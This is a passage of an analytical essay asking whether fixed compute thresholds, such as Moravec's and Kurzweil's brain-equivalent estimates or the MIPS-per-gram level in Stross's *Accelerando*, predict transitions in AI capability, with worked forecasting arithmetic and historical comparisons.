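# Do Fixed Compute Thresholds Predict Transitions in AI Capability?

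## What a compute-threshold forecast claims and how it is built

A compute threshold is a level of computing power at which a forecaster expects artificial intelligence to change. The roboticist Hans Moravec set his at the power of a human brain. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* puts one at a level of computing power per gram of matter. More recent forecasts use the world's stock of AI chips, or the number of arithmetic steps used to train a single model. Computing power appeals to forecasters because it comes in units, has decades of records and has grown steadily enough to extrapolate, while intelligence has no agreed scale. If a given level of compute brought a given capability, forecasters could read the date of the change off a chart of hardware. Most of the dispute is about whether compute and capability are linked in this way.

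### Measures of computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data (2025) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually hold numbers with a fractional part). FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a machine's speed. Older forecasts, including Moravec's, use MIPS, or million instructions per second. Any conversion from MIPS to FLOP/s is rough, because an instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch a number from memory or compare two of them. Levels in this field differ by factors of ten, called orders of magnitude, so writers use powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

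Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two main ways to estimate it when the developer doesn't report it. The first multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilization, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach. Utilization in large runs is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting on memory and the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to roughly 10^26 FLOP. The usual estimate for the run is 4×10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 40%.

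The second method counts the arithmetic operations inside the model. For each training example, each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) requires about two operations in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, which corrects the parameters. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

Neither method is exact. Epoch AI gives its figures 90% intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, 10 for less certain ones and 31 where the estimate rests mostly on plausible guesses. OpenAI's GPT-4, a common reference point for forecasts, is in the last group. Forecasters also have to choose conventions, such as whether to count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation or two, so their figures can differ by a factor of two even when they agree on the facts.

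Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it runs, including any extended reasoning before it answers. Installed compute is the combined speed of all existing machines, or of all AI chips. Analysts usually measure the combined speed of AI chips in H100-equivalents, and the total can depend on the number format they choose. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the 8-bit figure. H100-equivalents compare rated speeds and ignore differences in memory and software, so Epoch AI cautions that they are most accurate for training.

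Installed compute is very different from the compute used in a training run. Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Five of the leading developers were together using roughly 6 million, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used about half of its share for research and development and half for inference in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A forecaster therefore needs more than a good estimate of the world's chips to predict how large the next model will be.

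### The four parts and the crossing date

Every threshold forecast has four parts: a quantity, a level of that quantity, a growth rate and a claim that links the level to some capability. The first three give a projected date for reaching the level, and the fourth is needed to turn that date into a forecast about capability.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast is one example. His quantity is calculations per second, and his growth rate is the exponential improvement of computers. His level is 10^16, the top of a range of 10^14 to 10^16 that he drew from four estimates of what it would take to reproduce the functions of every region of the brain. On the link, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, says that 10^16 covers only the hardware. For the software, he separately forecasts that researchers will have reverse-engineered the brain's principles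 of operation within about twenty years. His link therefore includes a second forecast, and hardware trends are not evidence for or against it.

The date itself takes one line of algebra. Suppose the quantity stands at C0 in year t0 and multiplies by g each year. Then in year t it is

C(t) = C0 × g^(t − t0).

Set this equal to the threshold level C* and take logarithms, and the crossing date is

t* = t0 + ln(C*/C0) / ln g.

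Going from 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes ln(10,000)/ln 4, or about 6.6 years, at 4× a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) used that growth rate, put GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, and judged runs of 2×10^29 FLOP likely to be feasible by 2030. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so growth at that rate would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

An error in the threshold level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however distant that date is. If compute grows 4× a year and the true level is ten times higher, the crossing comes ln 10/ln 4, or about 1.7 years, later. An error in the starting point has the same kind of effect, so the factor-of-31 uncertainty in GPT-4's training compute shifts the date by about 2.5 years in either direction. An error in the growth rate compounds, so its effect increases with the distance to the threshold. Growth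 of 3× a year instead of 4× lengthens every wait by 26%, which adds about 1.7 years over four orders of magnitude and 3.5 years over eight.

The table gives the arithmetic at several rates. The recent ones come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Growth per year | A quantity that has grown at about this rate | Years to grow 10,000-fold | Delay if the level is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
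| 1.49× | AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 23.1 | 5.8 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 10.1 | 2.5 years |
| 3× | For comparison only | 8.4 | 2.1 years |
| 4× | Frontier training compute, as estimated in 2024 | 6.6 | 1.7 years |
| 5× | Frontier training compute since 2020, as estimated in 2026 | 5.7 | 1.4 years |

When compute grows quickly, an error in the threshold changes the forecast date less. Kurzweil's range of two orders of magnitude spans less than three years at 5× a year, but more than eleven if the added compute comes only from cheaper chips. However, the fast rates are the least likely to last. Part of the growth in training compute comes from spending, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is growing 3.5× a year. The 2024 study of scaling to 2030 projected that electric power would be the first constraint to bind,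 and that it would limit the largest training run to between 2×10^28 and 2×10^30 FLOP, even with training spread across many US sites. The formula assumes that g stays constant. If training compute grew 4× a year for the first two orders of magnitude and then slowed to the pace of chip performance per dollar, the 6.6-year wait would become nearly 15 years. Such a slowdown seems to me a larger source of error than the uncertainty in past growth, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year.

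The choice of which quantity to extrapolate matters as much as its growth rate. In one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while the raw 8-bit speed of the chips grew 2.6×, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If those rates held, a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years on the first measure and nearly ten on the second, though a single year is a poor basis for extrapolation. Other forecasters use effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year and so grows faster than either factor alone.

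### Three claims about the level

"AI will change at 10^29 FLOP" can mean at least three things, and people often shift between them. A capability may be impossible below that level of compute (a necessary condition), it may appear soon after compute reaches that level (a sufficient condition), or the rate of progress may change there (a trend break). None of these implies the others. For example, a capability could require 10^29 FLOP but appear only after another twenty years of software work, without changing the overall rate of progress.

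One system that has the capability but used less compute than the threshold is enough to refute the claim that the threshold is necessary. The best open models that run on one consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to *Epoch AI’s Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A claim that the largest models' scores on those measures required a data centre to run would therefore have been refuted within about a year. This evidence only applies to inference compute. A small model may owe its skill to a long training run, so refuting a claim about training compute takes a separate counterexample.

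The absence of a counterexample is weak support for a compute threshold. Developers with the most compute tend to get new results first, so for a while every system with a new ability will exceed any threshold set just below the compute used for the largest models.

The claim that crossing a threshold is sufficient is refuted if training compute crosses it and the predicted transition does not soon follow. To test this, the forecaster must have said how long "soon" is and what counts as a crossing. One company's largest run may pass a level well before dozens of other models do, and if the argument depends on many researchers having that much compute, the later date is the relevant one. Counting the models above a level is also difficult. Epoch AI notes that for levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which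 cover only notable models.

If compute crosses the threshold and the predicted capability doesn't appear, a defender of the forecast can reply that there is a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware is already powerful enough and only the software is missing. That may well be true, but it concedes that reaching the threshold is not sufficient for the transition. The defender can then claim, at most, that reaching it is necessary.

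Testing for a trend break requires a measure of capability that doesn't itself depend on compute, with enough data on both sides of the threshold. If the trend continues unchanged past the threshold, the claim is false. If the trend changes, the cause may still be something else that changed at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with two changes in method: the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

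In principle, one can separate the two explanations because developers reach a given amount of compute at different times. If the amount of compute matters, each developer's rate of progress should change when that developer reaches it, whereas if a new method matters, the change should follow the method's adoption, whatever the size of the training run.

### Why the curve cannot supply the level

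On an ordinary chart an exponential looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, and it is tempting to take the bend as the place where things change. There is no such place. Moving along the curve by s years gives

C(t + s) = g^s × C(t),

which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. Change the units on the vertical axis and the two are indistinguishable. As Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out, the apparent "knee" moves to a later date when one increases the vertical scale and to an earlier date when one reduces it, and on a logarithmic axis the whole curve is a straight line.

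Some other curves do have special points. Hyperbolic growth, C = A/(T − t), becomes infinite at the date T. The S-curve, or logistic, levels off at a ceiling and grows fastest when it is halfway there. This midpoint is of limited use to a forecaster because it marks the start of a slowdown in compute growth, not the transition that threshold forecasts try to predict. It is also hard to see in advance, because the S-curve at first looks much like an exponential. Modis calculates that when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. If the threshold lies above the ceiling, compute never crosses it.

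The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a stronger conclusion in the Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006. He argued that the idea of a "singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding, is meaningless. An exponential curve appears to turn vertical "just about now" from any point on it, he wrote, so people at any time in history could have drawn the same chart and announced the same imminent event.

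Part of his evidence was a chart of major events, extended to the present, with both axes logarithmic. Kurzweil had good grounds for rejecting it, because an exponential is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. But the argument about rescaling doesn't need that chart, and Kurzweil agreed about rescaling. He wrote that, mathematically, an exponential "looks the same everywhere".

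He answered that growth has explosive effects once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far larger even though the curve had the same shape. This is a fair reply to Kelly, because a smooth trend can still lead to an abrupt change, as when water on a steady flame boils at 100°C with no kink in its temperature beforehand.

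The reply also implies that a forecaster has to justify the choice of threshold separately from the growth trend. Ten million nodes mattered because of how many people there were to connect and what they could do once connected, and neither fact can be derived from the doubling rate. Similarly, the reason for choosing 10^16 operations per second or 10^29 FLOP has to come from something other than the growth of computing, such as a comparison with the brain or a measured relation between compute and performance.

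## Hardware as powerful as a human brain

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so an obvious threshold is the computing speed needed to do the brain's work. Forecasters call this brain-equivalent compute. It can't be measured directly because neurons don't execute instructions, so every estimate depends on some way of converting biological activity into computer operations. The best-known method is Moravec's, which starts with the eye.

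### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in the image that falls on it. Robot-vision programs do the same job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used them to put a figure on the retina's work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying the result for one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each result, so the equivalent computer speed is

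100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, a computer needs 100,000 times the retina's 1,000 MIPS to match the whole brain, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's figure allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a neuron. The figure depends on someone finding efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

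Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, and took the closeness of their chess match as support for the estimate. The check is weak, because nobody has measured that fraction. An estimate ten times higher would have made the fraction 1/300, which is just as believable for a game that brains did not evolve to play.

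The step from the retina to the whole brain is also open to dispute. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical neurons exchange 10^16 signals a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the useful result matters, not the number of switching events. He accepted that the retina is untypical but could not say in which direction this biased his estimate. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina because it has to be thin, or the need for transparency may have kept it from the best design.

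By 1998 Moravec had been revising his estimate for more than twenty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history himself.

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | No new method | A supercomputer, given the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
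| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain rose 100-fold, which adds about 13 years to his forecast if computers double in power every two years, as they did when he began. The price he expected anyone to pay for the machine fell by a factor of more than a million, which adds about 40 years. So his forecast moved later mainly because he changed his mind about who would build the machine. He had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and no government started one.

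### Other estimates of the same quantity

Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 is 100 times Moravec's, yet he expected cheap hardware to reach it sooner, so the two men disagreed about the growth of computing as well as about the brain. According to a timeline of his forecasts in the trade magazine Computerwoche, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, the entire brain to be simulated in 2025 and machine intelligence to equal a human's in 2030. In his 2005 book, he also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) by 2029, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

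In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating every neuron in the brain separately would take about 10^17 operations per second. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by about 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) each, 100 signals per second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal. As a lower bound he used Moravec's 10^14, which is a thousand times smaller because the program imitates groups of neurons instead. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5×10^12 operations per second. Assuming that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, he calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had access to such machines.

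The most thorough study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to a count like Bostrom's, but with lower signalling rates. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, to cover its effect on the next neuron and some learning, gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

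Carlsmith also considers Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina. He trusts it less, partly because the retina may be so unlike the rest of the brain. A third approach estimates a rough ceiling on the compute needed by combining the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He briefly discusses a fourth, based on how much information the brain moves around. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and he gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

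The uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing which biological details matter. One group of neuroscientists needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. But counting components can lead to large overestimates. Carlsmith applies this method to Nvidia's V100 chip, which has 20 billion transistors. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs.

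Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, or about 23 years of growth in chip performance per dollar at the recent rate of 1.49× a year. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a brain cover seven, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail is included. Emulation means copying the brain's workings instead of matching its performance.

These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, given the right software. Carlsmith points out that the minimum could be lower, because the brain's way of doing a task need not be the most efficient. The estimates are therefore poor support for the claim that AI can't reach human level with less. They also don't show that the right software will follow once the hardware exists. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody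 has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle.

### What the machine may cost

After choosing a speed, a forecaster must also choose a maximum price for the machine. Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any human can do, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

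Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought Moravec's price of $1,000 far too low. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. Moravec's machine, used 40 hours a week for three years, would cost about 16 cents an hour. Raising the acceptable price from $1,000 to $1 million means each dollar has to buy only a thousandth as much computing power. Grace assumed that computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, so the threshold arrives about 12 years sooner.

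The shift is larger when prices fall more slowly. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) found that hardware had recently taken 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. At that pace, the choice between $1,000 and $1 million moves the date by 30 to 48 years. By 2009, Moravec had pushed back his own forecast and expected the gap to close in another 20 or 30 years.

Grace also calculated what it would have cost in 2015 to run hardware matching each estimate of the brain's computing power. The cost was about $3 an hour for Moravec's estimate, $1,000 for Kurzweil's, and between $100,000 and $1 trillion for the three from Sandberg and Bostrom. By Moravec's estimate, such hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace observed that if this estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

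In its 2017 analysis, AI Impacts turned this spread into probabilities. It defined human-level hardware as hardware that matches the brain's computation at the cost of a human worker. It put that cost at $100 an hour, or about $2.6 million for a machine that lasts three years. The most extreme combinations of its inputs put the date when hardware reaches this level anywhere from 14 years before the analysis to 41 years after it. AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already reached this level, a 45% chance that it would do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would do so later.

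### Whose computer sets the pace

Moravec also drew on the history of AI to argue that its progress would follow the hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is roughly the brainpower of an insect. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) explains that AI researchers had moved to cheaper machines, from $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech, and robots drove across country. Chess programs had improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI was short of power, and they had always had access to the largest computers because manufacturers wanted the publicity.

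Hanson, an economist, asked which computer Moravec's argument was about. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, then a funder could speed it up greatly by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest machine anyone in AI has, then Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had more than 1 MIPS before 1990, and Hanson thought some had. He also questioned the choice of examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. There was no particular reason for progress on those problems to track hardware.

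Moravec replied to the historical point from experience. A few AI laboratories did receive the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 processors, but communication between the processors was so slow that his robot program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. He estimated that Hanson's proposal to move all the equipment to 1% of the sites would give each remaining site 100 times the computing power, an advantage of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's own logic the field would still come out ahead. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power. He claimed only that it was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

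A few days later Moravec offered a model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI requires 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach the required power in year 20. If the funder keeps only 125 researchers and spends the savings on hardware, this happens in year 17. With ten researchers and a $10 million-a-year supercomputer for each, it happens in year 14. Moravec thought that many discoveries depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

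Hanson responded that the model still lacked its most important part, a function relating successful discoveries to both computing power and the number of researchers. Without it, the model gives the date when the hardware will be ready and assumes the software will be ready too. He noted that if adding workers carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

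The question matters for testing Moravec's forecast, because the largest computer and the $1,000 computer reached his level many years apart.

### When the hardware arrived

The table lists when supercomputers passed three candidate levels. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lowest by 2005, when Bostrom recorded its speed as 2.6×10^14. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 in 2008, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011.

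The dates for $1,000 of hardware are rougher because they depend on the type of chip and the number format. At the prices AI Impacts collected, $1,000 bought between 3×10^11 and 3×10^13 FLOP/s in 2017. Carlsmith lists the V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000 in 2020, or about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000. If that figure grows 1.49× a year, it reaches 10^14 in about 2026. Consumer graphics cards, which cost less for the same speed, reached 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000 around 2020 in 16-bit arithmetic. The later dates assume the same growth rate from both starting points.

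| Operations per second | Leading supercomputer | AI at that time | About $1,000 of hardware | AI at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2005 | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI, by Bostrom's account | About 2020 to 2026 | Language models that write essays and working programs |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 2008 | Still no major breakthrough, by Bostrom's account | About 2026 to 2032, projected | Not yet known for most of the period |
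| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2011 | IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | About 2032 to 2038, projected | Not yet known |

The supercomputer dates count against the idea that enough hardware brings human-level AI. Bostrom accurately projected that machines would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008, yet in 2008, after they had passed it, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Moravec had correctly predicted that AI researchers would not be using those machines, and a defender of the idea can point to this. But that defense makes the forecast depend heavily on access to hardware and the development of software, which the brain comparison doesn't cover.

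Moravec predicted that $1,000 computers would perform 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s, and they arrived on time or slightly early. Kurzweil predicted 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 in 2020, which was too high by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Capable AI also arrived in the 2020s. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and found a few centuries more believable. His forecast was much closer than theirs. He was also partly right about the order in which machines would match human abilities. He pictured these abilities as a landscape gradually flooded by rising computer power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Machines mastered chess long before they could handle objects as well as people do.

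Running a modern model even takes roughly as much computing as Moravec estimated for a brain. At two operations per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8×10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At 10 to 100 tokens a second, that is roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. However, the match depends on the size Meta chose for the model, and smaller models do many of the same tasks with less computing.

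One correct date is weak evidence for the threshold, because forecasters have proposed so many others. The fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's 1974 level of 10^12 by 1997. On one of Sandberg and Bostrom's price trends, a $1 million machine would not reach their most demanding level until 2087. The proposed levels and prices imply dates spanning about 90 years, so capable AI would have matched one of them whenever it arrived in that period. Moravec's earlier forecasts, for about 1984 and about 2000, had failed. His 1998 forecast deserves more credit than a match found afterwards, because he published the level, the price and the decade in advance. But the match depends on the $1,000 price, and Grace's argument for paying far more is hard to rebut. Computing at Moravec's 1998 level became affordable at a worker's wage of $100 an hour in about 2009, well before AI could do such a worker's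 job.

Moravec's account also fits poorly with how AI advanced, because the $1,000 computer played little part. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B had a combined peak speed of about 1.6×10^19 FLOP/s, or 160,000 times his figure for the brain. Moravec foresaw that factories would train programs on large computers and copy the results into robots, but he imagined training computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. In his exchange with Hanson, he also allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power and speed up the work somewhat. A few companies did this on a scale he had not expected. The largest machines available to AI researchers therefore mattered more than the typical researcher's, which answers Hanson's question. Later forecasters so used brain estimates as a starting point to estimate the compute needed to train a human-level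 system.

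## Computing power per gram of matter and total installed computing power

The brain comparison sets a threshold for one machine. A forecaster can instead add up the computing power of every machine in existence and expect a change once the total is high enough. The threshold can be set on that total or on the total divided by a mass, which gives a density. Data on the total are better developed, but the density came first in fiction and is still useful for testing how much a threshold depends on its definition.

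### The threshold in *Accelerando*

In the second chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the narrator says that the solar system's installed processing power will approach "the critical 1 MIPS per gram threshold" in about eleven years. The narrator says the singularity will come after that, and describes it as a point beyond which extrapolation is meaningless. The narrator puts the mass of the planets at about 2×10^27 kg, so the threshold is a total of about 2×10^30 MIPS, or 2×10^36 instructions per second.

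The novel does not derive the level. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a speech in the first chapter, where the hero complains that the solar system is "dumb all over" and wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars to build computers. He imagines nested shells of machines around the Sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) had described such machines a few years earlier, with a power supply of about 10^26 watts (the whole output of a star) and about 10^26 kg of building material. MIPS per gram is a sensible measure of progress for this project, since it tracks how much of the available matter is computing. But nothing about the project makes 1 MIPS per gram more critical than 0.001 or 1,000.

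The novel's own figures are also inconsistent. The narrator says the 45,000 babies born each day represent 10^23 MIPS, or about 2×10^24 instructions per second per newborn. In the first chapter, Stross has factories making circuit boards that run at just over 10^16 FLOP/s, and puts the lower bound for a human brain about ten times higher, at 10^17. A newborn in chapter 2 is therefore about 20 million times as powerful as the minimum brain in chapter 1. Thirty million chips a day also represent 10^23 MIPS, so each chip is about 300,000 times as fast as a circuit board from chapter 1.

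The 10^23 figure was most likely meant as instructions per second instead of MIPS, which would make it a million times smaller. Each newborn would then have about 2×10^18 instructions per second, 20 times the lower bound, and each chip would have about a third of the speed of a board. Both discrepancies would be small enough to accept.

Correcting the error makes the date harder to meet, though. If production and stock grow at the same constant rate, the stock of chips would have to grow about 11-fold each year to reach the threshold on time, rather than the roughly 2.7-fold implied by the printed figures. The self-replicating machines in the plot might grow that fast, but no real computing industry has sustained such growth.

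Some readers still treat the book as a serious scenario. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* describes its broad outline as a fairly reasonable picture of gradual change. That judgement is about the story's politics and economics, so it can be right even if the threshold is arbitrary.

### Which mass to divide by

The table applies the novel's measure to real objects, counting one instruction as one FLOP. It uses 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^9 MIPS, for an H100 and Moravec's figure of 10^8 MIPS for the brain. The masses of the chip, card and server are approximate. The total for the world's AI chips is 20 million H100-equivalents, an estimate for the end of 2025.

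| What does the computing | Mass in the denominator | MIPS per gram |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | The silicon alone, about 1.5 g | 7×10^8 |
| One H100 | The card, about 1 kg | 10^6 |
| One human brain | The brain, 1.4 kg | 7×10^4 |
| One H100 | Its share of an eight-chip server, about 16 kg | 6×10^4 |
| One human brain | The body, 70 kg | 1.4×10^3 |
| All human brains | The planets | 4×10^-13 |
| All AI chips | The Earth | 3×10^-12 |
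| All AI chips | The planets | 10^-14 |

The computing power of a set of AI chips is 10^6 MIPS per gram when divided by the mass of their cards and 10^-14 when divided by the mass of the planets. The choice of mass changes the figure by twenty orders of magnitude but doesn't change what the chips can do. Even for one H100, the figure changes by a factor of 10,000 depending on whether the forecaster weighs the silicon or the server.

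Computers had reached 1 MIPS per gram of their own weight by about 2003, when a fast desktop machine ran at roughly 10,000 MIPS and weighed roughly 10 kg. The human brain passed that level in prehistory. If computing power is instead divided by the mass of the planets, all human brains together fall short of 1 MIPS per gram by more than twelve orders of magnitude. This second measure is a poor guide to the arrival of machine intelligence because it barely changed when human intelligence arrived.

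Computing power per gram also depends on what counts as computing. Living cells process information, and Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) estimates that Earth's biosphere does about a million times as much computation as all artificial devices. Including the biosphere would raise Earth's figure about a millionfold, again without making any machine more capable.

If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 1 MIPS per gram of the planets in about 35 years. That extrapolation means little because of the power required. Nvidia's B200 chip draws 1,200 watts and does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it uses roughly 475 watts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, reaching the threshold of 2×10^36 FLOP/s would take nearly 10^24 watts, about 1% of Bradbury's figure for a star and more than five million times the sunlight that reaches the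 Earth. Better chips would need less power, but a civilisation near the threshold would probably already have an enormous industry in space, so the transformation that the threshold is supposed to signal would be well under way before it was crossed.

### The physical ceiling

Physics does set a maximum number of operations per gram. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann derived a limit of mc²/h bits per second for a mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd obtained a similar limit from quantum mechanics, which allows a system with energy E at most 4E/h operations per second. One gram of matter contains 9×10^13 joules, counting all of its mass as energy, so

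4 × 9×10^13 / 6.6×10^-34 ≈ 5×10^47 operations per second, or 5×10^41 MIPS.

This is more than 35 orders of magnitude above an H100 card. A computer would have to use all of its mass-energy for computation to reach it, and its matter would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees.

Unlike the novel's threshold, the ceiling has a derivation, but it uses only mass, the speed of light and Planck's constant, and doesn't involve what the operations are for. On Moravec's estimate, brains produce human intelligence at about 37 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so nothing suggests that minds change character close to it. In an essay on planet-sized computers, Sandberg expects information processing to grow exponentially until it reaches the limits of physical law and technology, or enters some other regime. On that account, hardware stops growing at the ceiling. The ceiling can therefore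 rule out a threshold above it, but it gives no reason to choose any particular level below it.

### How Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips

Total installed computing power, unlike computing power per gram, can be estimated without knowing any mass, and there have been good estimates of it since 2022. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. It uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide a company's chip revenue among its chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its price to get the number sold. It then converts these numbers into H100-equivalents.

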